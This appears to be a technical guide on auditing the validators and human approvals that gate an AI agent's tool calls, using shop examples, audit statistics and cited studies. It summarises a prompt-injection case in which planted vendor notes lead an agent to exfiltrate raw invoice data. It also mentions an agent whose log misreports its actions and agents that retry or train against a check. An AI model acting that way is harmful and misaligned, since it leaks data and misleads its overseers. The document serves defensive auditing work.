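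A high approval rate does not show that a reviewer is catching unwanted calls. If 95 of 100 proposed calls are wanted, a careful reviewer approves 95 and one who never reads the calls approves all 100. To judge a reviewer, we need to know how many of the five unwanted calls she approves. If she approves four, her approval multiplies the odds that a call is wanted by only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, even if she approves every wanted call.

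The remedy is to ask the developer only about calls where the answer could change what happens. A developer who has to approve every read of an order is less likely to notice a request to delete one.

### Can anyone verify intent?

In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to a person's authorization. According to Bhatia and Neuman, the standard binds the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the person's open-ended instructions, but is not presented as enforcing them cryptographically. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but the name misleading, because it may lead auditors and users to think the system has verified what the person wanted, when a system can only estimate that.

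*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* instead defines intent as the enforceable content of a request, not the user's mental state. A check can then produce a definite result. For example, a call that spends €55 is within the limit if the request permits up to €60.

The estimate has to become a decision at some point, and this is where Bhatia and Neuman's approach gets difficult. Let p be the probability that an action is wanted, L the loss if it runs unwanted, and c the cost of interrupting the person. If her answer is reliable, acting is better than asking when

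(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

If interrupting the person costs €1, an action that could lose €10 should go ahead without asking only when the probability that the person wants it is above 90%. For an action that could lose €100,000, the probability must be above 99.999%. A team could check the 90% figure with a modest audit, but to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need to audit about 300,000 calls and find no errors.

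Bhatia and Neuman doubt feedback given after the event, so they think calibration may be impossible even in principle. But a team can ask people what they want before those people see any outcome, as Ren and colleagues propose for calibrating a robot in someone's home. Labeling took Ren's team between an hour and a half and four hours, with 400 examples in the longer case. Asking beforehand works for choices such as bed 4 or bed 6, but not for conditions that nobody thought to list.

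The conformal formula also limits how small ε can usefully be. With 400 examples, the position ⌈401 × (1 − ε)⌉ is above 400 whenever ε is less than 1/401, or about 0.25%. The robot then has no score to use as a cutoff, so it has to keep every option and always ask. For the most serious actions, a designer should require the robot to ask regardless of the estimate.

The definition based on the request makes checking easier, but it can allow an action that matches the request's wording and still defeats its purpose. Suppose the developer authorizes the agent to spend up to €60 today on replacement bulbs from a named shop. A €55 purchase would pass the checks on amount, shop and date even if the bulbs did not fit her lamps.

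This approach also relies on an estimate, because a language model may have written the certificate. When a log shows that a call passed, we can be certain only that the call matched the certificate.

Both approaches are useful if the system reports their results separately, as Bhatia and Neuman recommend, so that an auditor can test each one.

### When to act, limit, ask or refuse

Bhatia and Neuman argue that the required confidence should depend mainly on whether the action can be undone, because that determines whether a mistake can be fixed. Designers can use this as a starting point.

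| Case | Choice | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The request points to one target, and undoing the action is quick and complete | Act and keep a record | Hide a product page |
| The action is reversible for a while, or one mistake is cheap but many are not | Limit | Delay a deletion by 48 hours, or allow refunds only to buyers of the recalled lamp |
| The action is hard to undo, or two readings lead to importantly different results | Ask, showing the target and the effect | Drop a database, or cancel an order that ships tomorrow |
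| The account has no right to the action, the request contradicts itself, or nobody is available to confirm an irreversible step | Refuse or wait, and explain why | Delete another team's database |

Reversibility should not be the only factor. A €2 payment may be impossible to recover, but the time a developer spends answering a question about it could be worth more than €2. Muruaga adds up weighted scores for irreversibility, the extent of the possible damage and the sensitivity of the data, and requires approval above a cutoff. But low scores on two factors can hide a serious problem with the third. With equal weights and a cutoff of 0.5, a permanent deletion that scores 1 for irreversibility, 0.2 for extent and 0.1 for sensitivity averages 0.43, so it runs without approval. Deleting `shop_test`, which holds the only record of a colleague's unsolved bug, could easily score this way. It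 is safer to require approval for irreversible actions by default and exempt small losses, with a cap on their total.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on more than the software. A backup can restore `shop_live`, but not the sales lost while the website was down. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an agent reading an email it should not have read, which no system can undo. A designer should therefore ask what the people affected could get back, and by when.

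The agent should settle the likely questions before it takes an irreversible step. If it asks the user about her bank records after paying a holding deposit, she has worse choices than if it had asked before. She may also be asleep when the question arrives, so when she sets the task, she should choose what the agent does if she doesn't answer. Waiting is usually right for a deletion, but it can be wrong for a booking that expires in an hour.

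For steps that can be undone, Bhatia and Neuman propose deciding on the remedy when the system grants permission, and attaching it to that permission. An agent at another company that receives the authority to reserve money would also receive the authority and instructions to release it. They warn that developers may let agents guess more often if recovery is easy, though nobody has measured this in working systems. They would therefore record every reversal against the agent that caused it. The shop's developer could then see that her agent had hidden the wrong product page 30 times in a month, even if it restored each one before a customer noticed.

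## How to tell whether a passed check gives false assurance

Counting reversals reveals only the mistakes people noticed. To estimate how many unwanted actions get through unnoticed, the shop's developer has to audit the actions that passed the check. Suppose her business has grown, and customer-service employees now ask the agent to cancel, refund or readdress orders. Each of the agent's tool calls goes through a validator, labeled "order guard" on her dashboard.

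### An audit in five steps

She starts by writing down the claim that a pass is supposed to support. Her team may take a pass to mean that the employee wants the change, while the guard's code may check only that the order exists and its status allows the change. The claim has to be a sentence that could be false, because nobody can test a word like "verified".

Next she lists everything the guard reads, based on its code rather than its documentation. It reads the call, the list of tools, the order's record and the agent's account. It doesn't read the employee's message, so the same-inputs argument already rules out the larger claim.

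The list should say whether the check reads earlier steps as well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. A check can find the problem only if it reads both the original restriction and the record of where the file's contents came from.

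The third step is to build matched pairs. The developer runs `cancel_order(order_id=1042)` through the guard twice, once after a request to cancel order 1042 and once after a request to cancel order 1024. If the two verdicts match within every pair, the request has no effect on the verdict. She counts a pair as correct only when the guard passes the wanted call and fails the unwanted one. A guard that passes every call scores zero, and one that flips a fair coin scores about 25%.

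She also needs pairs in which the request stays the same and the call changes, since that is how an agent's mistakes reach the guard. *Emerging from Ground* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such mistakes as training data for agents, and it works for tests too. The method replaces a value that comes from the user's request with another of the same data type, so the call still parses. The replacement can be a broader term ("phone" for "iPhone"), a sibling ("train" for "flight"), an opposite ("most expensive" for "cheapest"), a similar phrase ("book review" for "audiobook") or something unrelated ("banana" for "smartphone"), though a guard that catches only unrelated replacements is not much use.

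Fourth, she draws a random sample of passed actions and asks the people who set the tasks whether they wanted those actions. Finally, she reports separately how often actions followed the rules and how often they matched what people intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, also recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

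The developer should ask employees two separate questions: "Did you want this change?" and "Should the agent have asked you first?" Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguishes between whether a task calls for an action and whether the person wants the agent to take that kind of action without asking. For example, booking a requested ride to the airport is part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to check with her before spending money.

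### One audit in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. In one month the agent makes 10,000 calls, of which the guard passes 9,600 and blocks 400. The developer samples 400 of the passed calls. The employees did not want 12 of these, so an estimated 3% of all the passed calls were unwanted.

Another sample would give a slightly different rate. If k of n sampled calls are unwanted, p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives this 95% interval:

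(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 165 to 500 unwanted changes that month. She then groups the sample by type of call.

| Kind of call | Sampled | Unwanted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | 12.3–37.5% |
| Everything else | 360 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.3–2.4% |
| All calls | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7–5.2% |

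The agent needs an intent check on cancellations much more than on anything else. If she looked at cancellations only because the mistakes seemed to cluster there, she should measure the error rate again on a fresh sample, since almost any data will contain some clusters by chance.

The audit so far measures the agent and the guard together. To find out what the guard contributes, she also has to review the blocked calls. Suppose she reviews all 400 and finds that 40 were unwanted, which means the guard also stopped 360 calls that employees wanted. If 3% of the 9,600 passed calls were unwanted, that adds 288, so the agent made about 328 unwanted calls and the guard stopped 12% of them. Without the guard, 96.7% of calls would have been wanted, compared with 97.0% of those that passed. The guard multiplied the odds that a call was wanted by only 1.1, according to the formula for the value of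 a pass, so the agent accounts for nearly all of the 97%.

Her report could say that all 400 sampled passes followed the guard's rules, and that employees wanted 97% of them, with a 95% interval of 94.8% to 98.3%. If she publishes only the first figure, readers will probably assume that employees wanted all 400.

A sample with no unwanted calls does not show that their true rate is zero. By the rule of three, if a sample of n calls contains no unwanted ones, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 calls. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 would still contain no unwanted calls about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 9,600 passes a month, a 1% rate means 96 unwanted changes.

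### What asking afterwards can reveal

An employee can usually say confidently that the agent cancelled the wrong order or refunded the wrong amount. Her answer is less reliable when she already knows the outcome, and Bhatia and Neuman warn that outcome bias heavily influences such feedback. If the agent cancels the wrong order but the customer who placed it is glad, the employee may report that the change was fine. If she asked for a refund and the customer complained anyway, she may remember the refund as the agent's idea.

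The developer can reduce this problem by showing the employee the original request and the exact call, without the result, and asking whether the call is what the employee meant. She can then ask separately whether the employee is satisfied with the outcome. The first answer belongs in the figure for intent, and the second measures tolerance. If a change takes effect after a delay, she can ask the first question during the delay, when there is no outcome yet.

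People's idea of a correct result can also change while an agent works. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed this among 12 employees of a large technology firm using an agent that operates a web browser. One of them noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. An audit a month later would probably count that action as wanted, although it wasn't what the person originally asked for.

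In the same study, an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two. An audit question should therefore show the server's record, not the agent's log.

The developer can test how carefully employees answer by telling them that the sample contains some altered records, then adding calls that she knows do not match their requests. If they catch only 80% of these and never reject a call they wanted, the true rate of unwanted passes is closer to 3% / 0.8, or 3.75%. She should also follow up with people who don't reply. If another 50 employees had ignored the question and none had wanted the change, the rate would be 62 in 450, or 14%.

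The developer should also record "not sure" as a separate answer, because forcing a yes or no would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

### Warning signs in the logs

An audit takes time, but logs can show sooner that a check deserves less trust.

| Warning sign | What the logs show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything passes | A pass rate near 100% for every kind of call, even in weeks with many reversals | Send calls that must fail |
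| The agent trained or retried against the check | Passes on later attempts with changed arguments, or a pass rate that rises after training while audits find as many unwanted actions as before | Audit late passes separately, and keep some tests out of training |
| Several checks read the same inputs | The checks fail the same calls and almost never disagree | Count them as one check |
| The name promises too much | A field such as `intent_verified` is true, but the recorded inputs contain no request | Rename the field after what the check reads |
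| Failed reviews count as refusals | Blocked calls with a timeout, an unreadable answer or no reason | Record "no verdict" as a third result |

A high pass rate can mean that the agent is good or that the check misses errors. Testing the check with calls it should reject helps to tell which, as long as some of those calls are valid in themselves but don't match the request. For example, an order guard may reject a call with a missing order number but still accept one for order 1042 when the user asked about a different order.

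People, like agents, can adapt to a check. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes organizations that respond to a failed proof by weakening the specification until the code passes. This is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary engineering judgment. It appears in the logs as a rule change shortly after a run of failures, followed by passes for the same kind of call. The paper recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code.

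Counting overlapping checks as independent can make a system look far safer than it is. Suppose each of three checks lets through 10% of unwanted calls. Only 0.1% of unwanted calls would pass all three if the checks' mistakes were independent, but 10% would pass if all three missed the same calls. The developer can find the real figure by running the same set of unwanted calls through each check and counting how many pass all three.

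Unusable reviews are easy to mistake for cautious ones, as the unreadable answers in the AuthorizationPairs experiments showed. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns "allowed", "violation", or, when it lacks evidence, "unknown". Their system blocks the action for both "violation" and "unknown", but a person reading the records can tell which one it was.

After repairing a check, a team should compare the old and new verdicts on each request. Jing and colleagues replaced a guard's simple answer with a longer one in an enforced format. In five of six runs, the new version allowed some lawful requests that the old one had stopped, but stopped others that the old one had allowed. The net change ranged from 3 fewer lawful requests allowed to 27 more, and nobody could have seen from the total alone that some were newly stopped.

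### Bugs in systems with proofs

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that software meets its specification. It is a much stronger check than an order guard, but verified systems can still contain bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

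| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A user could hide a second command inside the first one's arguments |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A test repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

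The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. That is impressive, since a year of bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12. Those systems were larger and in commercial use, so the researchers warn against comparing totals. The proofs worked, and the bugs were in components at the edges, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

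In the extreme case, a check passes everything, as happened when the prover crashed. The build tool stopped reading the prover's output after the first message, so it missed the next one, which reported the crash. The tool then accepted every program, including one that asserted something false, without warning the developer. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing a verifier with programs it must reject, on the machines that build the real product.

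Researchers tested specifications by deliberately breaking the code. In one system, they changed seven lines to switch off the protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that their specification did not require this protection, but did not consider the omission a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. A shop whose system charged a customer's card twice would probably consider it one. The proof could not settle the disagreement, which was about what the specification should have required.

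Later work has found more bugs at these edges, and some inside the proved part. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in the verified specifications and proofs.

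Bhargavan (2026), who made one of these libraries, had given a more favorable account that February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. Kobeissi disputes that in the later version, but they largely agree on the general pattern. Bhargavan writes that an older verified library had two specification errors in nine years, and that bugs were more common in its 1,800 lines of unverified code than in the 135,000 lines generated from verified sources.

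The tools themselves still need testing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes using randomly generated inputs to find errors in commercial programs that engineers trust when they approve hardware designs. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a similar case involving agent permissions. Random tests compared a formal specification with the running software, and on the 188th case the specification allowed a command that the software denied. Each component worked correctly on its own, but one used a permission name that was missing from another's list. For the order guard, the developer should test the rules, the code that translates the agent's call into the guard's input, and the code that turns the guard's output into "pass".

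### How a pass affects the next reviewer

A passed check can also make the next reviewer less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

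Programmers have trouble judging the checks that AI writes for them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers short functions with assertions, which are statements that should hold whenever the function works. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, a programmer's acceptance multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by only 1.45.

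Plain English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5). The assertions came from older models, but the difficulty was in how people read them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those may be harder to spot.

Hossain and colleagues studied approvals of agents' actions. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's restrictions. The fifth column is calculated from their counts.

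| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | An approval multiplies the odds that an action is legitimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
| The restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

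Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped more than showing a log, but this is uncertain because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with an interval that included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, so a log entry reading "approved by a human" needs its own audit.

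A user's sense of control is not evidence that a check protects them. In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. In a second group, a model screened the actions first. It referred all seven extra actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly choosing to be asked, and then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

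Some of those approvals may have been sincere. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but may have been welcome. In the third group, 74% of those asked also let it read private messages, and it is harder to believe that so many people wanted that. They were supervising a simulation with no real messages at stake, so they may be more careful in real use.

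Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface with 12 people, who found errors faster than with the old one, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A row of passed checks could easily make a process look reasonable in the same way.

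Language models that review another tool's findings show a similar weakness. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models code to audit and notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. A false assurance that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. One model, Kimi K3, disputed 61% of the false alarms but only 24% of the false assurances.

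The models could often have caught these errors. When DeepSeek's chat model was separately asked to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances. Telling it during the audit to treat assurances as unproven seemed to help at first, but the gain did not recur on new code. Checking the notes in a separate call and then showing the model which ones were false raised its accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. Removing all assurances made the model miss more vulnerabilities where the assurances were true, so it was not a good substitute.

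None of these studies measured how people respond to the same agent action with and without a passed check beside it. A team can test this on its own approval screen by planting a request to cancel the wrong order. Half of the reviewers would see the request with the label "order guard: passed", and the other half would see it without the label. The team would then compare what share of each group approves it.
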